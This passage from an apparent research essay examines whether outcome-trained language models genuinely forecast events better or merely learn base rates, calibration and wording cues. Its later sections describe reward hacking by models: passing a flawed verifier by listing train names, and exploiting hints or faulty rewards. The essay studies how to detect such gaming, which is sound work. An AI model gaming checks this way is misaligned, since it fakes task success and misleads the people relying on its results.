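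These percentages depend on the statistical model, which doesn't reproduce the observed scores exactly, but a rougher calculation from the published figures agrees with them. A model's average forecast can't be further from the Yes rate than its calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average. The untrained model's average was therefore at most 11 points off, and shifting all its forecasts equally could have improved its Brier score by at most 0.11², or 0.012. The Brier-trained version improved by 0.021, so a uniform shift explains at most 57% of the improvement.

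Someone who knew the answers could also have adjusted each range of forecasts separately. This more flexible correction would have improved the untrained model by at least the same 0.012, to 0.174 or better. It would leave at most 0.009 of the improvement from training unexplained.

### How solid the gain in ranking is

Turtel's team gives confidence intervals for the Brier scores but not for the AUCs. The improvement in Brier score from the Brier reward is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval: 0.012 to 0.031).

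Repeat runs suggest that the AUC of 0.751 was somewhat lucky. When the team trained the Brier version three more times, changing only the random seed, the AUCs were 0.733, 0.733 and 0.752. The average was 0.740, the same as for three runs with the log reward. A typical gain in AUC is therefore about 0.015 rather than 0.026.

Averaging out noise improves the untrained model about as much. When the team took the median of five answers to each question, the untrained model's AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.742 and its Brier score fell to 0.179. The median also helped the trained models, which all stayed ahead. The Brier version's AUC reached 0.771, and the other four reached between 0.747 and 0.752, at most 0.011 above the untrained model. The estimated contribution of information to the Brier version hardly changed, at 3.9%.

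Some gain in information therefore seems likely, at least with the Brier reward. But the method counts anything correlated with the outcomes as information, including the length of a deadline or patterns in how the program wrote the questions. The paper also doesn't say that the test questions came later than the training questions. If they covered the same months, the model could have learned during training how some of the events in the test questions turned out. Calculating AUC separately within groups of questions with similar deadlines and subjects would remove the simplest of these explanations.

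### Beating the constant forecaster without training

Untrained models can beat a constant forecast even without news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, giving them only the question. On the half that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, the best constant forecast scored 0.216, which corresponds to a Yes rate of about 32%.

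| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| Best constant forecast | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

All four Claude models beat the constant forecaster by a statistically significant margin of 0.024 to 0.033. Li and colleagues call it practically marginal, but it is as large as the whole improvement that Turtel's team got from training. Prior knowledge of the answers can't be the main reason for the margin, because Opus 4.1 did best and has the earliest knowledge cut-off of the four, March 2025. Some of the models may still have known some of the answers, since Sonnet 4.6's stated cut-off is January 2026.

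A lead over the constant forecaster is therefore weak evidence about training unless we also know the untrained model's lead. Improvement over the untrained model can also mislead. The small Qwen model could improve by 0.018 by learning to give every question the same 32%, which would discard any information its forecasts had contained about the events.

A model can lose to the constant forecaster and still be able to tell which events are more likely. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four untrained models on whether large cancer trials would be completed. By one definition, 94.1% of the trials were completed, so a constant forecast scored 0.057 (lower is better), and none of the models beat it. After a simple correction to their probabilities, all four models beat it, with scores from 0.041 to 0.055. The models could already tell which trials were at risk,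 but poor calibration had worsened their scores.

### Improvements that nobody has split

In the worked example from Thinking Machines, training doubled Qwen's lead over the constant forecaster and tripled GLM's. A uniform shift in the forecasts is unlikely to explain this, because Qwen's average forecast would have had to start 17 points away from the Yes rate, and GLM's 23 points. Correcting overconfidence could explain more of the gain, but the company gives no AUC or calibration error, so readers can't tell how much. It does report that the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 72.9% to 75.3% for Qwen and from 72.5% to 78.3% for GLM. But lowering every forecast can also raise this share if a model leans towards Yes on questions that mostly resolve No.

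The way the questions are built also lets a model rank them better without getting better at forecasting. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid became three questions, one for each team and one for a tie, and exactly one of them could resolve Yes. Events typically had two options but occasionally had more than 100. A model that learns to start near one in three for each outcome of a football match, and near zero for each candidate in a contest with dozens, will rank the questions well without knowing anything about the teams or candidates. This is sound reasoning about contests, but it is much easier to learn than predicting who will win.

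In a student thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy trained Qwen models of three sizes to match Polymarket prices, with two runs for each size. The scores below are log scores measured against the price, so higher is better.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
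| 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |

Scores for all three model sizes levelled off in the same range, and both the best and the worst single run came from the largest model. If training had improved how each model used its understanding of events, the larger models should have scored higher. Levy's explanation is that the short news summaries limited all three. Or all three may have learned something so simple that size didn't matter, such as the usual price. A model that always forecast the average price would score −0.42 if that average were 15% and −0.30 if it were 9%. Averages that low are plausible for the most heavily traded Polymarket questions, many of which are about long shots, but the thesis doesn't report the average.

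Levy also tried training on outcomes, using questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models ended up giving the same answer to every question, as a sceptic would predict, but that answer was 50% rather than the Yes rate. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that dividing by the spread of scores had probably weakened these results as well.

### Recalibrating the untrained model

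The most direct way to find out how much training adds beyond calibration is to correct the untrained model's probabilities and compare again. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b, fitted to questions with known answers:

log-odds of the new forecast = a × log-odds of the old forecast + b

Changing b moves the forecasts up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it can use any rule that never reverses the order of two forecasts. Neither method uses the content of the question, and neither can improve the ranking of the forecasts, apart from small effects of ties. If training still gives better forecasts after this correction, it must have taught the model something beyond this kind of adjustment.

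The correction has to be fitted to outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) moved forecasts away from 50% by a fixed amount taken from earlier work, which worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154.

Igoe's team ran the comparison on its biological hypotheses. It fitted Platt scaling on half of the test set and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Model | Brier score | After recalibration | AUC |
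|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with written reasoning, untrained | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Qwen without written reasoning, untrained | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Claude Opus 5, untrained | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |

Recalibration alone produced 91% of the improvement from training for the model that wrote out its reasoning, and 73% for the other model. Training raised the other model's AUC from 0.661 to 0.773, a much larger rise than any Turtel's team found. Half the hypotheses were true, so the model could not have gained this by expecting No. Training can evidently teach a model to tell true hypotheses from false ones when there are tens of thousands of similar examples. But world events are more varied, and trainers usually have far fewer examples of them.

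### Recalibration on questions about world events

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the same comparison for event forecasting. It tests two outcome-trained models, OpenForecaster-8B and the model from *Future-as-Label*, alongside the Qwen models they were trained from. The 1,614 test questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, and 83% resolved No, so the best constant forecast scores 0.141.

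| Forecaster | Brier score | After isotonic regression | AUC before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.661 |
| Average of ten forecasts from it | 0.143 | – | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-32B after *Future-as-Label* training | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.633 |
| Average of ten forecasts from it | 0.169 | – | 0.661 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.663 |

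Recalibrating the untrained 32-billion-parameter model produced the same Brier score as training it. When both versions were recalibrated, the trained one's score was better by 0.003. For the smaller model the difference was 0.002. The average of ten answers from an untrained model also ranked the questions at least as well as a single answer from the trained model. If Dai's team had averaged the trained models' answers too, those models might well have done better again, as they did in Turtel's experiment.

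The comparison puts the trained models at a disadvantage in two ways. Dai's team fitted the corrections on 1,917 earlier questions from the same two sites, so the corrections could reflect those sites' Yes rate, while the *Future-as-Label* model had learned only from generated questions. The team also describes no search for news, so the models apparently worked from the questions alone, although both trained models had learned to forecast from news extracts. If training mostly taught them to use evidence, this test would not show that improvement.

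Another result from the same paper makes small gains in AUC look less impressive. The team trained a language model with only 1 billion parameters to adjust other models' forecasts after reading the question. Trained on outcomes alone, it raised the AUC of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.661 to 0.684, slightly more than *Future-as-Label* training did. Given the question without a forecast, it still reached 0.650. A model that small, with no access to news, is unlikely to be reasoning about politics and economics. It had probably learned which kinds of question on these sites tend to resolve Yes, and an outcome-trained forecaster could raise its AUC by a few hundredths in the same way.

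The results on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi, were mixed. Untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.238, better than the same model after isotonic regression (0.244) and the *Future-as-Label* model (0.258). We would expect this if isotonic regression and training had both mostly captured how often questions of the original kind resolve Yes. But OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.244, better than untrained Qwen3-8B at 0.258, while isotonic regression left the untrained model's score unchanged. So for the smaller model, some of the benefit of training carried over to Kalshi.

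A fair experiment would train a model on the outcomes of a set of questions, separately fit a correction to the untrained model's forecasts on the same questions, and test both with the same news. No published study of event forecasting appears to have done this, although fitting the correction takes almost no compute.

### Training on shuffled outcomes

Besides teaching the model about events, training makes its answers steadier and stops it from leaving out its forecast. Recalibration can't reproduce these two effects. A control that includes them is to shuffle the outcomes among the questions and then train the model as usual. The tariff question might then get the answer to a question about a football match. The Yes rate stays at 27%, but the outcomes no longer have anything to do with the events.

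In the best-known precedent, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards considerably improved some Qwen models at maths problems but did little for other model families. The rewards contained no information about the right answers, so training must have brought out something the models could already do. In a smaller test of this kind in Levy's thesis, a Qwen model rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format got about 67.5% of its maths problems right, compared with 75% for one rewarded for correct answers. A third version learned from simulated outcomes, so that a problem with the answer 30 counted as a Yes 30% of the time. It averaged about 65%, no better than the version rewarded only for format. The third version's training divided by the spread of scores, so its result may be weak evidence about better methods.

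The results of a shuffled run would get better and then worse. Training on shuffled outcomes moves every forecast, on average, towards the Yes rate. In the example with ten questions, the 80% forecasts would move towards 40%, and the 40% forecasts would stay where they are. Halfway there, the model would answer 60% and 40%, and its Brier score would have improved from 0.24 to 0.22. By the end it would answer 40% to every question and score 0.24 again. A researcher who looked only at the end of the run would miss the improvement and conclude that the model learns nothing from shuffled outcomes. It therefore makes sense to compare the runs at their best points, using AUC as well as the Brier score.

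Several runs of each kind would also be needed, because AUC varied by about 0.02 between Turtel's repeats. Most forecasting studies report one run per condition, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards in maths, used 16 or 32.

A finer version of the control could separate knowledge of events from shortcuts. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which is about a different problem, describes a shuffle that keeps the mix of labels the same at each level of difficulty. Forecasting researchers could likewise shuffle outcomes only among questions from the same source with similar deadlines. The control model could still learn that one site's questions usually resolve No and that distant deadlines favour Yes. To beat it, a model trained on the real outcomes would have to learn something more specific, such as how trade negotiations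 tend to end or which kinds of news report to take seriously. No forecasting study appears to have published either version of the control.

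## What happens when the question, the evidence or the share of Yes answers changes

A model that has learned only the Yes rate of its training questions, or only which wordings go with No, should make predictable mistakes when researchers change the question, the evidence or the share of Yes answers. Three imaginary forecasters help show what each change can detect. The constant forecaster answers 27% to every question. The wording-reader reads the question but not the news, and gives any change a 15% chance and the status quo an 85% chance. The event forecaster weighs the news about each case.

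Researchers have run most of these tests on models not trained on outcomes, and two of the tests only on maths, code or logic puzzles. The results are therefore more informative about the tests than about outcome training.

### Reversing the question

A forecaster's probabilities that the tariffs on India will end by 1 March and that they will still be in force then should add up to 100%. The constant forecaster's add up to 54%, while the wording-reader's and the event forecaster's both add up to 100%. Reversing a question can therefore reveal a habit of answering No, but not a habit of expecting nothing to change.

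*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on 78 events from Google's internal prediction market. A basic prompt that only asked for a probability beat every prompt that used a strategy known to help people, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides. Its Brier score of 0.122 was also better than the traders' 0.133. The researchers then used reversed questions to investigate this surprising result.

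Pratt's team suspected that PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities, which helped on a set where most events resolved No. They reworded the events to describe the opposite outcome and subtracted each new forecast from 100%. The forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to only 86% on average, so this method raised the average forecast for the original events from 25% to 40%. The Brier score worsened to 0.181.

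The low forecasts help to explain how the basic prompt beat the traders, but they don't explain its whole score. Pratt and colleagues' separate scores for events that happened and events that didn't imply that about a quarter resolved Yes, so the best constant forecast would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 did far better than that with the original wording, but only slightly better with the reversed wording. The rise in the average forecast accounts for only about a third of the difference (0.15² is about 0.02, out of 0.06), so PaLM 2 must also have become worse at telling the events apart, or more erratic.

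Models released since PaLM 2 have leaned the other way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the chance of events by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If such a model overestimates the chance of both an event and its opposite, the two forecasts add up to more than 100%. Outcome training that lowers all its forecasts will bring the total down to 100% and then below it. A total of 100% partway through training could therefore be a coincidence.

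A more recent repeat used GPT-5.1 with web search, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives its Brier score as 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. The forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but there was typically a gap of about 22 points. Averaging ten runs of each question cut the squared gap by 76%. If the runs were independent, about 85% of the squared gap was random variation, and the gap that persisted across runs was only about 8 points. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence of a learned habit.

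Forecasters can also fail this test because they misread the question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) added words such as "not" and "never" to ordinary questions and found that both open and commercial models often repeated their original answers. A forecaster that overlooks "not" gives an event and its opposite the same probability, just as the constant forecaster does, even if it worked out that probability carefully from the news. Asking whether the tariffs "will still be in force" avoids the problem because it poses the opposite question without "not". The inverted pairs in *OptimismBench* (2026) are a useful example because the description of the situation stays the same and only the question changes. Its scenarios are everyday situations with stated base rates, such as a student preparing for an exam.

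The closest result for outcome-trained forecasters comes from Chandak and colleagues, who found that negation errors rose 46% after they trained OpenForecaster-8B. Running each question several times and reporting the totals would show whether the model had started to lean towards No or had only become less consistent.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

Negation is one of ten checks that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives from the rules of probability. The checks don't require known outcomes, so researchers can already apply them to questions about 2028. But a forecaster can satisfy most of them without knowing anything, by giving the same probability, c, to every question. The negation rule then becomes c + c = 1, which holds only at 50%, and the conditional rule becomes c × c = c, which holds only at 0% and 100%.

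In the table, f(P) is the forecast for event P, and f(Q if P) is the forecast for Q assuming P happens.

| Check | Rule | Constant forecasts that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same forecast | All |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, f(P) is no higher than f(Q) | All |
| And | f(P and Q) is no higher than f(P) or f(Q), and at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 | All |
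| Or | f(P or Q) is at least as high as f(P) and f(Q), and no higher than their sum | All |
| And–or | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P or Q) + f(P and Q) | All |
| Expected evidence | f(P) = f(P if Q) × f(Q) + f(P if not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | All |
| Negation | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | 50% |
| But | f(P or Q) = f(P) + f(Q and not P) | 0% |
| Conditional | f(P) × f(Q if P) = f(P and Q) | 0% and 100% |
| Chained conditional | f(P) × f(Q if P) × f(R if P and Q) = f(P and Q and R) | 0% and 100% |

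A forecaster that gives the same probability to every question satisfies at least six of the ten rules. If that probability is 0%, it satisfies nine, failing only negation. No single probability satisfies all ten, because the negation rule holds only at 50% and the "but" rule only at 0%. Paleka's team acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks.

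In practice the checks allow some leeway. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against them. A set of forecasts fails if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a trader would get from forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite. For a constant forecaster, the guaranteed profit on the negation check is

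−ln(4c(1 − c))

This is 0.24 for a constant forecast of 27%, far above the limit. Constants between about 45% and 55% pass.

The wording-reader passes the paraphrase and negation checks if it identifies which answer means no change. The conditional check is harder to pass. If the wording-reader gives 15% to P, 15% to Q if P happens, and 15% to both happening, it fails, because the probability of both should be the product of the first two, about 2%. But it could learn to multiply whenever a question joins two events with "and". It would then pass while still treating every pair of events as unrelated.

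Paleka's team tested forecasters that used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that some consistency checks tracked accuracy much better than others. Errors on the conditional check had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, and 0.20 and −0.11 for expected evidence. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

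Making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found a similar separation between accuracy and consistency. Its team used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune a Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for groups of related questions. The training used outcomes and a penalty for contradictions. The revisions improved Brier scores by 9.3% and reduced negation errors by 89%. Without access to GPT-5.1's reasoning, the fine-tuned model still removed 82% of the contradictions among alternative outcomes, but it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Training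 without the penalty improved the Brier score by 9.7% but reduced these contradictions by only 52%.

OpenForecaster-8B improved on most of the ten checks but not on negation. A model drifting towards the same low probability for every question would show this pattern, although other changes could also produce it.

### Changing the share of Yes answers

If half the questions in a new set resolve Yes, the constant forecaster's answer of 27% scores 0.25 + 0.23², or 0.303, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. But an event forecaster can also score worse, as explained earlier, if someone balanced the set by discarding No questions after the outcomes were known. Reporting AUC as well makes the result much easier to interpret, because discarding No questions at random leaves a forecaster's AUC about the same. A good forecaster still ranks the questions well, the constant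 forecaster stays at 0.5, and the wording-reader keeps whatever AUC it got from its cues.

Pratt and colleagues kept the same questions but gave events that happened and events that didn't equal weight, by averaging the Brier scores of the two groups. The traders then came first, at 0.175, and the basic prompt fell behind them, at 0.196. Averaging forecasts from several imagined experts, one of the worst strategies on the ordinary score, became the best of PaLM 2's methods, at 0.186.

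This weighting rewards forecasters for answering higher than they should. If every event in a set has a 25% chance, the best answer under the equal weighting is 50%. The traders' average forecast was 33%, compared with 25% for the basic prompt, so part of their advantage may come from the weighting. The reweighted scores are good evidence that PaLM 2's low forecasts had helped its original score, but weaker evidence about which forecasters understood the events better.

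Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules can't show how outcome-trained models handle a change in the share of Yes answers, because its training and test questions had almost the same Yes rate. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same events, with half the questions reworded for one copy so that Yes and No swap, and then give both copies the same new questions. If the copy that had seen more Yes answers gave higher forecasts across the new questions, the difference would come from how the training questions were worded, not from the events.

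### Changing the evidence

Neither the constant forecaster nor the wording-reader changes its forecast when the news changes, so changing the news is the most direct way to tell the wording-reader from the event forecaster. But a forecaster can respond to the news and become less accurate.

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine. Sixty-five asked whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date, and only 3 of those resolved Yes. Giving each of the 65 a 5% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.044.

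The team asked three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, to predict the market's price up to a week ahead. In the first version, the models received only a description of the market and its recent price. Other versions added a price chart, English-language news, or a full set of English sources including maps and traders' comments. The baseline forecast was that the price would not change.

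With the full set of English sources, all three models did worse than this baseline on the territorial questions. They did better with only the description, the price and the chart. Their average overestimate of the chance of capture, compared with the market, grew from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points with the English sources. When these sources raised a forecast, the change was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Each model would have beaten the baseline if its upward predictions had been ignored.

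As a control, Khandoga and colleagues tested a fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes. It was wrong about as often as the other three when the English sources raised its forecasts, so the problem seems to lie mainly in the coverage. The effect remained when the team reversed the questions, but the sources did not make the forecasts worse on the 46 diplomatic questions. The evidence is stronger for an upward bias than for a loss of accuracy, because the differences in average error were not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. The team also measured the forecasts against the market's price rather than what happened, and traders overestimated captures by 3.5 points.

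On these Ukraine questions, a forecaster that ignored reports of advances would have done better than one that believed them. The models had no outcome training, but such training on these questions would reinforce discounting the reports, because rollouts that did so would usually earn higher rewards. That habit would help while the front moved slowly but would produce bad forecasts if it collapsed. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

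Random variation complicates this test too. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), running the same small Qwen forecaster twice on the same evidence changed its forecasts by 6 points on average and flipped 12% of its answers. Because adding any relevant text may shift a forecast, the team also gave the forecaster five balanced articles per question as a placebo and counted only the effect of misleading articles beyond that of the placebo. A test of outcome-trained models would need both repeated runs and a placebo.

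Afifi and colleagues changed the evidence available to an outcome-trained model by showing or hiding the market's price. Hiding the price worsened the Brier score by about 0.04 for both the trained model and the original, and by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models. These differences were several times larger than any effect of training in the study. A forecaster that gave every question the same probability would have scored the same with and without the price, so both versions of the model must have used it. Training seems to have made little difference to how much they relied on it. But a model can score better with the price just by copying it. With prices visible, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market's 0.189.

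The *AlphaBet* experiment described earlier is a better test because it gave the trained and original models the same articles, and gave the trained model's articles to other models. Researchers could also change one fact in the evidence at a time, such as whether two governments have announced a draft agreement, and check whether the forecast moves by a sensible amount.

### Answers settled before the reasoning is done

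A forecast may come with a long argument that did not influence it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in maths and code problems by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and measuring how far its probabilities had already concentrated on a few possible answers.

They gave small Qwen models three kinds of shortcut. In one version, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer. In another, the models trained on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question number of a maths problem. In the third, the training reward had a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of five as a correct maths answer. They counted a response as using a shortcut if its answer passed only with the hint or flaw in place.

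The models tended to settle on an answer earlier when they used a shortcut. For one model, the AUC for telling shortcuts from honest reasoning ranged from 0.78 to about 0.9 in maths and from 0.64 to 0.77 in code. The method doesn't require the right answer, which would be useful in forecasting.

But settling on an answer early is less suspicious in forecasting than in maths. The constant forecaster would fail this test, and so would a careful forecaster estimating the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 next year, whose first estimate would already be about right. A model could also pass by trying several other numbers before returning to its usual one. Afifi's trained model would pass on the question about Trump and Iran because it revised its forecast sharply, but its first guess would have scored better.

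*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related idea to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A rational forecaster's starting estimate shouldn't predict whether it will revise up or down. If a forecaster usually ends higher when it starts at 70% and lower when it starts at 30%, its reasoning is probably entrenching the first guess. The test doesn't penalise a sound first estimate that needs no revision, but the constant forecaster also passes because it never revises anything.

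### Scoring an answer on an equivalent task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting shortcuts from a model's answer alone. Each puzzle describes several trains and gives the direction of each. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train with a red car goes east". A model using a shortcut instead lists the eastbound trains by name, and a simple checker accepts the list because every direction is correct.

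The team then gave the trains new names and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still worked, but the list failed because it contained the old names. Models that were trained to reason by reinforcement learning, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes submitted such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle and 84 at the highest.

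Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker that set the reward. With the simple checker, a growing gap opened between scores on the original and renamed puzzles. When the checker used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the shortcut, though only in one kind of logic puzzle.

This test can't be applied directly to forecasting, because a probability doesn't include a rule that someone could apply to the same case with different names. Researchers could change the names in the question and the news and ask the model again, but a different forecast wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because names are often legitimate evidence. A forecaster who knows how a president has treated past deadlines should change their forecast when the question is about someone else.

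Trainers could instead reward a model on both the original and the reversed wording of every question. Suppose each original question asks whether something will change, and 27% of the changes happen. A model that answered 27% to every question would score 0.197 on the original questions but 0.303 on the combined set, where the best constant answer is 50%, which scores 0.25. Training would no longer favour a habit of answering No. But a model that always put the chance of change at 27%, however the question was worded, would still score 0.197. To do better, it would have to learn which changes were more likely.

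### New questions in real time

Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents a model from remembering the outcome or finding it in a search, but the model can still rely on base rates. If the new questions come from the same site as the training questions, a forecaster that gives the right Yes rate as its probability for every question can do as well as it did in a backtest.

Mantic wrote in a guest post for Thinking Machines that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been to combine off-the-shelf models with specialised research. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast.

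The tuned o4-mini bot from the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament is an exception, but its results are hard to interpret. On the 35 questions where it competed with ordinary o4-mini, it did better on the nine numerical ones but worse on the 26 yes-or-no ones, scoring −0.70 against ordinary o4-mini's 2.40. Always answering 50% would also have beaten it on the yes-or-no questions.

The two bots differed in more than their training. The tuned bot used three teams, each with a researcher and a forecaster, and another agent to reconcile their answers. The ordinary version did its research once and took the median of five forecasts. Forecast accuracy also made up only 60% of the reward. The other 40% was a grade for reasoning, so this wasn't outcome training in the strict sense.

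Two of the questions suggest that the bot had learned something other than to expect No. One was whether Metaculus users would still give the clothing company Inditex more than a 40% chance of remaining among the EU's ten most valuable companies. The bot found a ranking that put Inditex tenth, slightly ahead of the next company, and answered 58%. The ordinary version answered 20%, and the question resolved Yes.

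The other question was whether users would raise their forecast that certain American tax credits would start to require domestic materials. The bot found several law firms' analyses of a new requirement and answered 74%, while the ordinary version answered 15%. The users' forecast didn't rise enough and the question resolved No, so a stronger tendency to predict no change would have helped. The developer concluded that the bot had learned to rely on authoritative sources, but not to estimate whether other forecasters would notice them in time.

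These examples also show that 35 questions can establish little. The developer puts the bot's gain on the Inditex question at 77 points and its loss on the tax question at 62. The bot's total deficit on the 26 yes-or-no questions is about 81 points, so one or two different outcomes could have erased it.

Turtel and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many questions a live test needs. Their confidence interval for the Brier-trained model implies that its improvement varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With that much variation, it takes about 225 independent questions to distinguish an improvement of 0.02 from luck (at two standard errors). With 26 questions, the improvement would have to be about 0.06.

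Repeating a live test for every new model would be slow, so *ForecastGym* (2026) collects evidence while questions are open and lets researchers replay it later. It compares this evidence with the results of later searches on 60 settled questions. A language model that knows the outcomes checks for information from after the forecast date, regardless of the date on the page. *ForecastGym* also labels whether the evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome, against it or both ways. A forecaster that uses the news should do better when the evidence pointed towards the outcome than when it pointed against it. Among questions that resolved the same way, the constant forecaster should do equally well in both cases.

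### What each test rules out

| Test | What a good result rules out | How the test can mislead | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed questions | Giving the same low probability to everything | The wording-reader passes by expecting no change; a good forecaster fails if it overlooks "not" | Forecasting, mostly with models not trained on outcomes |
| Paraphrase, "and", "or" and similar checks | Erratic or contradictory answers | Every constant forecaster passes | Forecasting, including OpenForecaster-8B |
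| Conditional checks | Constant forecasts other than 0% or 100% | A model passes by treating all events as unrelated | Forecasting, including OpenForecaster-8B |
| A different share of Yes answers | Dependence on the old Yes rate | Wording cues may still work; honest forecasts score worse if someone balanced the set after the outcomes | Forecasting, by reweighting PaLM 2's scores |
| Changed evidence | Ignoring the evidence | A model passes by believing every report or copying the market's price | Forecasting, including Afifi's trained model |
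| Early commitment | Settling on an answer before reasoning | A model passes by considering other numbers first; a sound first estimate fails | Maths and code |
| Rescoring on an equivalent task | Answers that depend on particular names | Patterns that don't involve names survive; in forecasting, names can be real evidence | Logic puzzles |
| New questions in real time | Remembered or leaked outcomes | A constant forecaster with the right Yes rate does well; small samples reward luck | Forecasting, including the tuned o4-mini bot |
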